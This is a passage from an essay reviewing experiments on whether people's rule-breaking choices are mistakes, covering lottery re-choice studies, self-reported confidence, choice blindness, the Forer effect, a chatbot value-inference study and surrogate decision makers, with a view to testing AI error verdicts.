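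The 37% who left the conflict alone are harder to interpret, since they kept both a rule they said they wanted and the choices that broke it. Some may think a good rule can have exceptions. Others were probably tired. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they selected more rules and had more conflicts. They left 33% of these unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Changing a choice is therefore stronger evidence that it was a mistake than keeping it is that it was sound.

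### Some rules persuade people more than others

The 47% average also combines results for very different rules. The table shows how often people changed their lottery choices to fit each standard rule and its opposite.

| Rule | What it requires | Changed to fit the rule | Changed to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
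| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, always do so | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, changing that part should not change your choice | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | If you pick A over B, still do so when each is mixed in the same way with C | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
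| Stochastic dominance | Pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these data rule by rule in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They reproduced the published figures exactly, but objected that the original analysis treated several conflicts from one person as if they came from different people and gave more weight to rules tested with more lotteries. After correcting for both problems, they found that people revising their choices clearly preferred only two of the six rules to their opposites, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. For the other four, they found no robust evidence that people regarded violations as mistakes.

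That conclusion is firmer for some rules than for others. For consistency, the comparison rests on only seven conflicts because so few people selected its opposite, and people changed their choices to fit consistency itself 79% of the time. For branch independence, there is a difference under the original statistical method. The evidence on independence is much better, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested it online with 500 people. Those participants changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite also in 31%.

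Bayle and colleagues then recruited 451 people online to test independence of irrelevant alternatives again. The rule was selected by 78% and its opposite by 51%, so at least 29% selected both. People who had selected the rule and broken it reversed an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% among people who had selected and broken the opposite rule. The difference is statistically clear, but people still left about four in five violations of the rule unchanged, even though it is one of the two rules with the best evidence.

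Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity may explain the differences between rules. Stochastic dominance, independence and branch independence involve combining lotteries, which is hard to do in one's head. People may want to follow such a rule and still not see that they have broken it, even when they are told so on screen. If so, a violation they refuse to take back may still be a mistake. The rival explanation is that they understand the rule and reject it, in which case calling the violation a mistake is a false alarm.

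Neither explanation seems to fit every rule. Few people would knowingly turn down a better chance of more money, so the low figure for stochastic dominance probably reflects confusion. For independence, Bayle and colleagues lean towards the view that people reject the rule, since people in the Allais experiments kept breaking a closely related rule after reading an argument about the specific lotteries they were choosing between. The particular lotteries may also matter. In two of the transitivity tests, one option was so clearly the best that anyone who broke the rule probably wasn't paying attention and would have had no reason to defend the choice.

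### Good reasons for breaking a rule

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, deliberately used lotteries that might give people a reason to break the rules. One pair looked like this:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Each lottery has a 20% chance of paying €30. Lottery 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and lottery 2 only a 38% chance, so anyone who follows stochastic dominance would choose lottery 1. But in the last column, someone who chose lottery 1 gets nothing and sees that lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who dreads that regret may prefer lottery 2, even though it has a slightly smaller chance of paying €9.

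Herweg and colleagues gave 237 people two problems like this one, with the lotteries laid out in this way or described in words that gave the same information, and 52% broke the rule at least once. Another 112 people saw the same lotteries as simple lists of prizes and probabilities, and none broke it. This result fits both the complexity explanation, because the lists make the better lottery easy to spot, and the regret explanation, because they hide the situation that a person might regret.

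The researchers made further changes to Nielsen and Rehbeck's design. They left out the control rules, because sensible rules may look more attractive beside absurd ones, and called the remaining rules "choice assistants". They also let everyone review all their choices, including people who had not selected a rule and people who had not broken it. On average, 61% of people selected each rule, from 40% for branch independence to 83% for stochastic dominance.

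Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person took it back and ended up wanting the rule. They counted it as intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and ended up not wanting it. About 70% of the clear cases were intentional. When they looked only at people who had selected the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the share of intentional violations fell by around 30 percentage points for each rule, from 73% to 43% in the case of transitivity. So much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from whom the researchers allowed to reconsider. Anyone can receive an error verdict, including people who never wanted to follow the rule, so the wider group is more relevant for testing a machine.

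"Intentional" may be too strong a word, however. In just 29% of these cases, people had changed their minds about the rule after seeing their own choices. In the rest, they had not selected the rule initially and left it unselected. Some surely had a reason, but others may not have understood the rule or may have wanted to finish a 90-minute session.

Even so, the results for transitivity are hard to reconcile with a single verdict on everyone who breaks it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, most people who had selected the rule changed the choices that broke it, but in this one, even people who had selected it were about evenly divided. Whether an intransitive choice is a mistake seems to depend on the options and the person as well as the rule.

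### Simpler explanations

If people keep breaking rules because they find them complicated, they should take back more of their violations when the rules are easier to understand. Benjamin and colleagues tested this by splitting independence into six simple rules. Each rule requires a person to answer the same way when the same choice appears in two forms. Under one of them, a 50% chance of getting a 50% chance of a prize is worth the same as a 25% chance of that prize.

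In one study, 596 Cornell University students chose between hypothetical retirement investments. When a student answered two versions of a choice differently, the screen showed both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in each or to choose differently. The student could then change either answer, both or neither. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole procedure.

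Among those who came back, the share of paired answers that conflicted fell from 22.4% at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second. Violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%. This supports the complexity explanation, since some apparent rejections of independence seem to disappear when people can see what the rule implies.

The exception among the six rules was that a decision partway through a plan should not depend on whether the person turned down a safe option to get there. Conflicts with this rule went from 13.9% to 14.2%. These conflicts are reminiscent of Allais's problem, in which people seem to care about the certain fortune they gave up, but Benjamin and colleagues looked for a common pattern and didn't find one. About as many students became more cautious after turning down the safe option as became bolder.

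The improvement in consistency also partly wore off between sessions, which were a few weeks apart. Students began the first session with an average of 1.1 sets of intransitive choices, ended it with 0.1, and began the second with 0.8. Among students who saw the same amounts of money both times, 72.5% of initial choices matched across the two sessions, compared with 77.7% of final choices. That difference is smaller than one would expect if reconsidering had mainly uncovered preferences the students already had.

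Benjamin and colleagues also asked many of the students why they had changed an answer. In 46% of cases, they said they had made a mistake when they first chose. In another 38%, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers count both as support for the rules, because they believe that thinking about the questions helped students understand their preferences. That may be true, but a student who now wants something different hasn't admitted to a mistake, since the earlier choice may have suited what they valued at the time.

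### Changing a choice for the wrong reason

People may change an answer just because they don't like to seem inconsistent. To guard against this, Benjamin and colleagues also invited students to reconsider some pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, but made conflicting pairs agree 46.0% of the time. So they didn't change their answers merely because they had the opportunity. They may still have changed them out of embarrassment about being inconsistent, because the screen showed them whether their answers matched.

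Control rules, which are absurd, are a better check because a conflict with one also makes a person look inconsistent. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, when participants resolved a conflict by changing either their choices or the rule, they changed their choices 79% of the time for a standard rule and 36% of the time for a control rule. The 36% is a rough estimate of how often people give way to a rule regardless of its content. It may be too high for people in general, because people who select an absurd rule are probably more confused or more compliant than average.

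Nielsen and Rehbeck also found that careful reasoners were less likely to revise their choices to fit independence and more likely to drop the rule. In the online experiment, participants took a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. People with above-average scores, who were better able to follow the explanation, did so in 27% and 30%. The low scorers may have made more careless choices and so had more to correct, or they may have been readier to defer to a rule.

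Some people would have changed their minds without an explanation. Someone who finds two lotteries about equally good may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and neither choice is a mistake. Others correct themselves when they have a few more seconds. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment by Crosetto and Gaudeul on the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of one option makes that option more popular. The effect appeared in people's first choices but not in their final ones, although they had only 20 seconds to change their minds and nobody explained anything. A fair test of an error verdict therefore has to measure how often people reverse such a choice without hearing the verdict.

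The hardest problem is that many choices can't be repeated. In most of these experiments, people faced exactly the same lottery the second time because nobody had drawn a ticket yet. But the dieter can't choose again whether to eat last night's cake, and if he turns down cake tonight, it may only be because he had some yesterday. Someone who sold their house and has since seen prices rise faces a different market and knows something they didn't know when they sold.

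Researchers can sometimes avoid this by stepping in after a person has decided but before the decision takes effect, for example while an order is waiting to ship. Otherwise they have to rely on self-report, asking what the person would choose if they were back in the original situation. That keeps the options the same, but the answer has no consequences, and the person has to imagine being as hungry or as ignorant as they were then.

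### When a model calls every violation an error

A language model trained on economics textbooks could easily learn to call every violation of these rules a mistake, but if informed re-choice is the standard, many of those verdicts would be wrong. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, when people's lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had earlier said they wanted to follow, they changed the choices less than half the time. Herweg and colleagues' figures imply that in 380 cases a person's original choices broke a rule at least once. Only 73 of these (19%) were clearly mistakes in the person's own later judgment, while 167 (44%) were clearly intentional and the rest were ambiguous.

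These rates come from lotteries that researchers chose because people tend to break rules on them, so the rates would not apply directly to ordinary decisions. They also leave out mistakes that people failed to recognise.

Such rates would still matter for a method like that of Horter and colleagues, which gives a rating less weight the more likely it seems to reflect a bias. Suppose a model sets that probability, D, to the rate at which people take back choices that violate a rule. With Horter and colleagues' settings for their larger dataset, a rating would get a weight of about 0.11 at the average rate of 47%, but about 0.86 at the 34% rate for independence. A model that used the average for every rule would therefore remove most of the influence of choices that violate independence, even though people usually stand by them.

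A more careful model would account for whether the person wants to follow the rule and whether the options give them a reason to break it. It would count a reversal as good evidence of a mistake only if people reverse such choices much less often after a bad explanation, or none. It would also give less weight to a kept choice as evidence that the choice was sound, especially if the explanation was difficult or came at the end of a long session.

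The same caution applies to the dieter's change of mind between morning and evening. In 2022, Humphrey and Meickmann tested a rule against such reversals by giving people arguments and letting them choose again. Their results were similar to those for the Allais problem.

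## Can people say whether their own choice was a mistake?

The dieter can't order last night's dinner again, but someone can ask him how sure he was when he ordered the cake, whether ordering it was a mistake, or whether he accepts a model's verdict that it was. The answers can differ, though researchers sometimes treat one as a substitute for another. He may have been unsure only because he had never tried that cake, and still think he was right to order it. Or he may have had no doubts at the time and now think he was wrong. He may also accept the model's verdict because the explanation that comes with it is convincing, although he would have said no if simply asked whether he had made a mistake.

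### Choices with a provable answer

To test how well people's answers detect errors, researchers need some choices where one option was provably better. Bernheim and colleagues included such choices in a series of experiments with over 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

In the main experiment, 999 people each made 20 choices between two bags of coloured tickets. Some choices involved a lottery. For example, every ticket in one bag might pay $14, while half the tickets in the other paid $30 and the rest paid nothing, for an average of $15. Other choices looked much the same but involved no risk, because every ticket in the second bag paid the same amount, shown on screen as a calculation such as 0.5 × $30. Taking $14 over a certain $15 is an error, but nobody can prove that it is an error to take a safe $14 over the lottery.

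The safe amount was $1 above the lottery's average value in about half the choices and $1 below it in the rest, so someone who cared only about averages would have taken it about half the time. People took it about three quarters of the time. They chose the riskier option more often when the researchers divided both options' chances of winning by five, which turns the example into a choice between a 20% chance of $14 and a 10% chance of $30. Economists call this shift the common ratio effect. Expected utility theory rules it out for the same reason that it rules out the usual answers to Allais's questions.

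Bernheim and colleagues compared three tests that economists use to decide whether these two habits, caution over small sums and the common ratio effect, are errors or express what people really want.

### Three tests that disagree

In the comprehension test, people fill in a table for each bag with the chance of drawing each colour and what it pays. A wrong entry suggests that the choice is unreliable. In the confidence test, people rate their confidence in a choice from 0 to 100, and low confidence counts as a sign of error. Pattern matching involves checking for the same habit in a setting where it is provably wrong. If people avoid the bag with the sum even when there is no risk, their caution about lotteries may come from the same error.

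| Test | Result | What it implies about caution |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | People took the safe amount 75% of the time when their tables were right and 67% when they were wrong | It doesn't come from misunderstanding |
| Confidence | People took the safer option in 43% of choices rated below 50 and 78% of the others | Bold choices are the suspect ones |
| Pattern matching | People took the safe amount in 76% of lottery choices and the equivalent option in 64% of riskless ones | Cautious choices are the suspect ones |

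The tests also gave conflicting results on the common ratio effect. It was stronger among people who had filled in their tables correctly, and it reversed among choices made with low confidence, but a similar effect appeared in the riskless choices. A model trained to predict low confidence would therefore tend to label gambling as a mistake, while one trained on pattern matching would tend to label refusing to gamble as a mistake.

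The riskless choices show how well the comprehension test detects errors. People who had filled in the tables correctly chose the larger payment 97% of the time, compared with 65% for everyone else. But the test missed about a quarter of the wrong choices. Some of the people who made those choices may have distrusted their own arithmetic, since they leaned towards the option that needed no calculation.

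The test also flagged about 17% of the correct choices. Bernheim and colleagues are not very concerned about this, because someone who misunderstands the options but still picks the better one was lucky, and a lucky choice is poor evidence of what a person wants. That is a good reason for a machine to learn less from the choice, but not for it to tell the person that they chose wrongly.

### What people mean by low confidence

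Bernheim and colleagues consider false alarms worse than misses, so they checked whether people who report low confidence think they may have chosen badly.

They had another 600 people make similar choices and then rate eight possible reasons for being less than fully confident. To make the reasons clear, each came with an example about a man called Chris, who was choosing between two social events. Four of the reasons suggest that the person sees room for improvement:

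- they didn't fully understand the options
- they may have misapplied their own criteria
- they hadn't thought carefully enough about what they wanted
- they had used a mental shortcut that might have misled them

The other four do not. The person may see more than one right way to think about the choice, be unsure how they will feel about the result, have picked a risky option, or like both options about equally.

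For the lotteries, a reason that suggests room for improvement got the top rating in only 22% of cases, while a different reason did in 87% (the figures overlap because of ties). In half of all cases, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky. Someone can be certain that a gamble is worth taking and still report low confidence because they may lose. The same confusion makes people regret good bets that turned out badly, but here it comes before the result. It would also explain why the confidence test flagged so many bold choices.

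A more precise question helped only a little. The researchers asked 349 people how certain they were that an option was their best decision, given their preferences and the available information, and checked that they understood the question. The share of cases in which at least one top-rated reason suggested room for improvement rose to 38%, but in 81% of cases at least one top-rated reason still did not.

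Confidence was more informative about the riskless choices, where it was strongly related to choosing correctly. For these choices, people's top reasons suggested room for improvement in 52% of cases. So a person's doubts may be good evidence of an error in arithmetic but poor evidence of an error in weighing up what they want. The dieter's low confidence might only mean that he didn't know how good the cake would be. High confidence wouldn't show that he had chosen well either, since people are often very confident in false beliefs.

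One could object that the eight reasons are self-reports too, and people may not know why they felt unsure. Bernheim and colleagues reply that anyone who distrusts those answers cannot rule out the explanations that involve no error, and so has no basis for treating low confidence as an admission of error. They think it may be reasonable to ask people directly whether they understood the options, but doubt that people would interpret subtler questions about their thinking consistently.

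### Mistaking a sum for a gamble

Pattern matching avoids these problems because it doesn't ask people for their opinion of the choice. But in the riskless tasks, many people thought they were choosing between lotteries. In about 12% of cases where people filled in the tables before choosing, their entries showed that they expected different tickets to pay different amounts. In those cases they took the supposedly safe option 71% of the time. In the others they took it 53% of the time, close to the 50% that correct choices would produce.

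In a separate experiment, the researchers added a red box reminding people that the task involved no risk. The figure was then 56%, compared with 64% in the original experiment for people who had no reminder and filled in the tables only afterwards. With real lotteries, people remained as cautious as before. Many people seem to have applied their attitude to risk where there was none. That was an error in the riskless tasks, but it does not show that the attitude itself is mistaken.

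The economist Ryan Oprea, who had used pattern matching to argue that these habits are mostly errors, disputes this explanation. He attributes the link with misunderstanding to inattentive people who take shortcuts in every task. Bernheim and colleagues reply that inattentive people should also show the habits more strongly with real lotteries. In their experiments, however, the habits were slightly stronger among people who made no errors on the comprehension quiz. Oprea found the opposite in his own data, so the disagreement is not fully settled.

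The disagreement matters for language models because they can easily make the same inference. A model that has learned about biases from textbooks may call a choice an error because it resembles one that was an error in an experiment. But the riskless choices show that people can make similar-looking choices for different reasons, and sometimes only the person who chose can say what they thought their options were.

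### What people cannot see in themselves

People may also be wrong about why they chose something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, and that when asked to explain a choice, they work out a plausible cause, much as an observer would. In one study the paper describes, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it.

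If the stockings had differed in quality, the same habit could have led the shoppers to pick a worse pair, and they would then have denied the cause of their mistake. So when a person rejects an error verdict because they don't recognise the bias it describes, we learn little about whether the bias affected their choice.

Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never properly defined the mental processes they said people cannot observe, and a reanalysis of a related experiment by Nisbett found that people did have some access to these processes. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended reports people give while working on a task. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, took the debate between the two pairs of researchers as typical of how polarised views on introspection had become. Researchers disagree less about reports given afterwards, which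 often omit forgotten steps or include invented ones. Asking the dieter at the table is therefore a better way to learn what he was thinking than asking him later.

Even people who could observe their own thinking might not judge it fairly. People tend to see bias more readily in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Çeliktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) measured this tendency. Participants rated things such as Airbnb listings, in which irrelevant details like a person's race varied. They later judged how much bias had influenced a set of ratings. Some saw ratings labelled as their own, and others saw ratings they believed an algorithm had made. In some of the experiments, the "algorithm's" ratings were really the participant's own.

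People saw more bias in ratings, and were more likely to correct them, when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm rather than from themselves. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, this happened even when they could earn a cash bonus for matching the judgment of someone else who had seen the same decisions. They saw about as much bias in other people's decisions as in an algorithm's, so suspicion of algorithms alone doesn't explain the result. They were no less willing to admit that defensible considerations had influenced their own ratings, and went easier on themselves only over influences that would have embarrassed them.

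A tester has a reason to hide from people that the choice they are judging is their own. If a dieter reads about a stranger with the same goals who orders cake after a bad day, he may call the order a mistake more readily than he would if it were his own. But he knows only the stranger's goals and that the day was bad, while he knows more about himself, such as whether he had planned the cake all week and how much he enjoyed it.

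Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their own feelings, evaluations and plans. An error verdict usually combines a claim about one of these with a claim about a cause. For example, a machine might tell a dieter, "You care about your health, and you ordered the cake because you were tired." The dieter is the best judge of whether he cares about his health, though he can be wrong, but he may be no better than a careful observer at judging whether tiredness led him to order the cake. If a tester asks only whether he accepts the whole verdict, his answer combines his judgments of both claims. The tester would learn more by asking him what he wanted from the dinner and looking elsewhere for evidence about tiredness.

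### Defending a choice one did not make

People may give reasons even for choices they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the picture they had chosen and sometimes asked them to explain their choice. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other picture instead.

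Participants spotted only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when counting those who said later that they had noticed something. Their explanations for swapped pictures were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for pictures they had really chosen. Some gave reasons that could not have applied to their original choice, such as preferring dark hair when they had picked the blonde. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) later replied to critics in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, where they presented choice blindness as a way to continue the work Nisbett and Wilson had begun.

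If people will defend a choice they never made, their defence of a real choice is weak evidence that it was sound. Their admission that a choice was a mistake is also weak evidence that it was one. Someone who is told that they acted on impulse may find reasons to agree as easily as these participants found reasons to like a face they had not chosen.

But the participants may have noticed the swap and said nothing. The British Psychological Society reported Johansson's reply that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect was real. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested the objection with a computer version of the experiment. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs, swapped the chosen picture eight times per person, and measured their pupils, which widen in surprise. Afterwards, they revealed the trick and asked people to pick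 out the swapped pairs from a sheet.

Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps when they happened. Afterwards, they picked out 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and they wrongly picked very few of the other pairs. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key. Most of the ten people who never mentioned a swap thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for them.

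Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are much less blind to their choices than the original study suggested. The evidence is weaker for faces. In a second experiment, which used black-and-white portraits, 23 people later picked out only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, though unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. A card someone has just handed over is also harder to doubt than a picture on a screen. Other studies suggest that people notice more swaps when they care about the choice, as children did with familiar brands of chocolate.

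Covert detection is at least as worrying as blindness for someone testing error verdicts. If people knowingly invent reasons because they think the experiment requires it, they may also agree with a verdict because they think the machine or the researcher expects them to. Their agreement would then come from politeness and be almost no evidence that their choice was a mistake. Asking them again in private, after making clear that the verdict could be wrong, would help show how many had only gone along with it.

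### Descriptions that fit everyone

A person can also sincerely agree with a verdict that has little to do with them. In a study published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them what looked like an individual report. All the reports were identical, and he had taken most of the sentences from an astrology book. The students rated how well the report described them on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3.

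One of the sentences Forer gave his students said that they sometimes doubted whether they had made the right decision. Almost anyone would agree with that, so a chatbot that said it after every purchase would score very well if the only measure were how many users accepted its verdicts. The same applies to "part of you knew you shouldn't". Most of the statements Forer's students accepted were probably true of them, but the students mistakenly took this as evidence that the test had revealed something about them in particular. An error verdict is therefore worth testing only if it would be false of many other people who made the same choice.

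### A month with a chatbot

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied how people respond when an AI describes their values in detail. Twenty people, all in their twenties and from the researchers' wider networks, chatted for about a month with a bot called Day, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to act as a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants also completed a standard 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and concern for nature. They then spent up to two hours examining what an AI had inferred from their chats.

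In one part, participants read answers to personal questions they might ask a new friend, and rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer sounded like them. An AI had written the answers from four different sources, which participants learned only after rating the answers.

| What the AI based its answer on | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire | 4.62 |
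| Random values | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person's views | 2.27 |

The rating for random values shows roughly how highly people rate answers that use no information about them. Some participants gave these answers middling scores because the answers were pleasant and general enough to suit anyone, which is close to what Forer found. But answers based on the chats scored more than a point higher, so participants were not just accepting whatever they read. However, the ratings reflect style as well as values, so a participant might recognise their own way of talking and overlook an opinion they don't hold.

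The AI also tried to fill in the questionnaire as the participant would, using only the chats. It gave the same answer as the person 30% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 64% of the time. Two sets of random, evenly spread answers would match 17% of the time and be within a point 44% of the time, so the AI had learned something, but not a great deal. Participants then compared two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and the other on the AI's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen chose their own and five chose the AI's.

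Participants could then read the AI's reasoning for each of the 57 answers. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI can understand human values. But someone could believe this about AI in general and still think the AI had misjudged them in several places.

### Insight or persuasion

The five who preferred the AI's chart may have recognised a better account of themselves. One realised that she had misread some of the questions about leadership, which the AI had interpreted correctly. Another said that she tended to choose answers in the middle of the scale, which she attributed to being Korean, and that the AI's bolder answers might suit her better. Both found specific faults in their questionnaire results by comparing them with the AI's. The label "AI" and the explanations could not have swayed the choice of chart, because participants saw them only afterwards.

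We would also expect about five out of 20 if ten people could tell that their own chart was better and the other ten guessed. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to repeat the comparison with the same people or ask them how strongly they preferred the chart they picked.

People's reactions after reading the AI's reasoning look more like persuasion. One man had rated the importance of his country's security 5 out of 6. The AI gave it 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. The AI had treated his silence as evidence about his values, but people value many things they don't mention to a friendly chatbot. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*,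 a later paper by Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), adds that several participants noticed themselves deferring as they did it.

Participants did not always defer to the AI. Another man had given caring for nature the top score of 6, and the AI had given it 2. He stood by his answer and complained that the AI should have inferred it from his interest in meditation. The AI's explanations could change people's minds, but the study cannot show which changes were improvements.

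People may not be able to tell reliably whether an AI has influenced them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports experiments in which people made judgments after interacting with an accurate, biased or erratic algorithm. The biased algorithm increased people's bias as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy. But people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, and they did not report significantly more influence from the biased algorithm than from the erratic one. So people who say that an AI only helped them see what they already believed may be sincerely mistaken.

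Better evidence would come from varying the explanation while keeping the person the same. If the man who changed his mind about national security would have agreed just as readily with a fluent argument that he cares about it deeply, his agreement is better evidence of the argument's fluency than of what he cares about. False verdicts can therefore serve as a control, much as absurd rules did in the lottery experiments. Researchers could also ask him again some weeks later, without showing him the AI's reasoning. If he went back to his old answer, that would suggest the explanation had only a passing effect. If he kept the new one, he might have learned something about himself or simply remembered the argument.

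Researchers could also test whether the AI's account of a person predicts what he does, such as how he divides money between causes, better than his own account does. If it did, that would be fairly strong evidence that the AI's account included something he had missed, but it would not settle what he values. One woman in the study gave caring for nature 5 out of 6, and the AI gave it 2. She thought the difference was fair, because she cared about nature a great deal but did little for it. The AI's score would probably predict her behaviour better than her own. But if she cares as much as she says, her behaviour may be the mistake, and a machine that persuaded her to accept the lower score would keep her from seeing it.

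## Can other people tell whether someone made a mistake?

A dieter who orders cake may defend the choice because he made it. His dinner companions have no such stake, and people see bias more readily in others than in themselves, so they may notice that he only orders dessert after a bad day. A tester can also describe the case to hundreds of strangers, who will often agree with one another.

Asking many people helps if each is more often right than wrong and they err independently. If each observer has a 60% chance of judging a choice correctly, a majority of 101 observers will be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared misconception lowers each observer's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and the vote will look just as decisive. The value of a consensus among observers therefore depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes, which depends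 on who they are and what they are judging.

### What experts buy for themselves

The best case for relying on expert observers comes from what experts buy for themselves. A store-brand headache remedy works like the national brand but costs less. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014) found in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* that pharmacists choose the national brand only 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer. Pharmacists are spending their own money, so their purchases suggest what other shoppers would do if they knew as much. A poll of ordinary shoppers might favor the national brand, because many of them wrongly believe it works better.

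If pharmacists and ordinary shoppers differ only in knowledge, and knowledge only ever turns people away from brands, then 17 of every 26 branded purchases by ordinary shoppers are mistakes. A model that called all 26 mistakes would be right about two-thirds of the time, but nobody could tell from the purchases alone which third it got wrong. Pharmacists may also differ in other ways, such as how much comfort they take in a familiar box.

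Expertise matters less for most food, although chefs devote 12 percentage points less of their spending on staples such as salt and sugar to national brands than similar non-chefs do. After extending the analysis to 50 health categories and 241 food and drink categories, Bronnenberg and colleagues concluded that misinformation and related mistakes explain a sizable share of the extra money people pay for branded health products, but a much smaller share for most food and drink.

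Experts are most useful when nearly everyone has the same aim and only the facts are in doubt. People who buy headache remedies want relief, and doctors who review a colleague's treatment plan mostly share the colleague's aim. A dietitian knows better than the dieter how cake will affect his weight, but not how much he values the pleasure of eating it.

### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

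The dieter's wife may know what he cares about even if a dietitian doesn't. Medical researchers have tested this kind of knowledge because doctors often ask relatives to decide for patients who are too ill to decide for themselves. The relatives are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment.

To test how well relatives can predict a patient's treatment choices, researchers ask patients who can still answer which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and ask their relatives to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies and found that the predictions were right 68% of the time. People whom the patients had chosen to represent them did no better than others, nor did people who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

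Random guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, and always guessing what most patients want could do much better when most want the same thing. Patients may also overestimate how well others know them. In *Substituted judgment*, an early study of this kind, chronically ill elderly patients said whether they would want resuscitation in their current health and if they had progressive dementia. Most expected their relatives and doctors to represent their wishes accurately, but neither group predicted them reliably.

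Combining several relatives' opinions doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Surrogate decision making*, Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) tested 64 families on 24 medical scenarios and found that decisions shared among relatives were about as accurate as those of a single representative. If the relatives' errors had been independent, a family vote should have done better.

### Why observers err in the same direction

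Observers make the same errors partly because they judge other people by their own ideals. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021), participants decided which sums of money, paid at different times, another person could choose from. They often removed the options that paid sooner, even though they could have given advice instead. They believed that removing them helped the other person.

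Participants who removed impatient options from other people's choices acted as if they wanted those choices to match their own aspirations, which Ambuehl and colleagues call ideals-projective paternalism. They were not mainly protecting others from temptations that they themselves wished they could resist. Economists usually justify such interference by saying that immediate money tempts people to act against their own better judgment, but participants also removed the impatient options when every payment was delayed. Their choices in the laboratory also predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported.

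Observers who admire thrift would probably agree that someone who chose a smaller, earlier payment over a larger, later one had made a mistake. Their agreement would show that they share an ideal, but the person may have had a good use for the money right away.

Observers can be influenced by their own preferences even when they know the chooser's. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) describes experiments in which participants could intervene in someone else's choice. They intervened over 60% less often when the chooser was fully informed, so they cared whether the person understood the options. But when participants knew what the chooser preferred and intervened anyway, their own preference influenced the option they imposed about as much as the chooser's did.

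Observers also tend to think that people are good deep down, by the observers' own idea of good. In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they themselves approve of. In one case, a Christian man believed that homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to men. Liberals tended to see his attraction as his true self, while conservatives tended to see his belief that way. If he started a relationship with a man, the two groups would probably disagree about whether he had betrayed his values or finally acted on them, even though both had read the same description.

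People's judgments about whether someone values a thing, is happy or has shown weakness of will are very close to verdicts about error. Earlier studies found that these judgments depend on whether the observer approves of the person's behaviour. If one man resolves to diet and then eats cake, and another resolves to cheat on his wife and then stays at home, both have broken a resolution, but observers would be much more likely to call the dieter weak-willed. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) reused the materials from the earlier studies in five experiments and traced the differences in judgment to beliefs about the true self.

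These biases should matter little when observers judge a choice between two identical painkillers, because few people have moral views about painkillers. They should matter more for choices about food, money, sex and work, where an observer can easily mistake a chooser's different values for an error.

### Models that agree with observers

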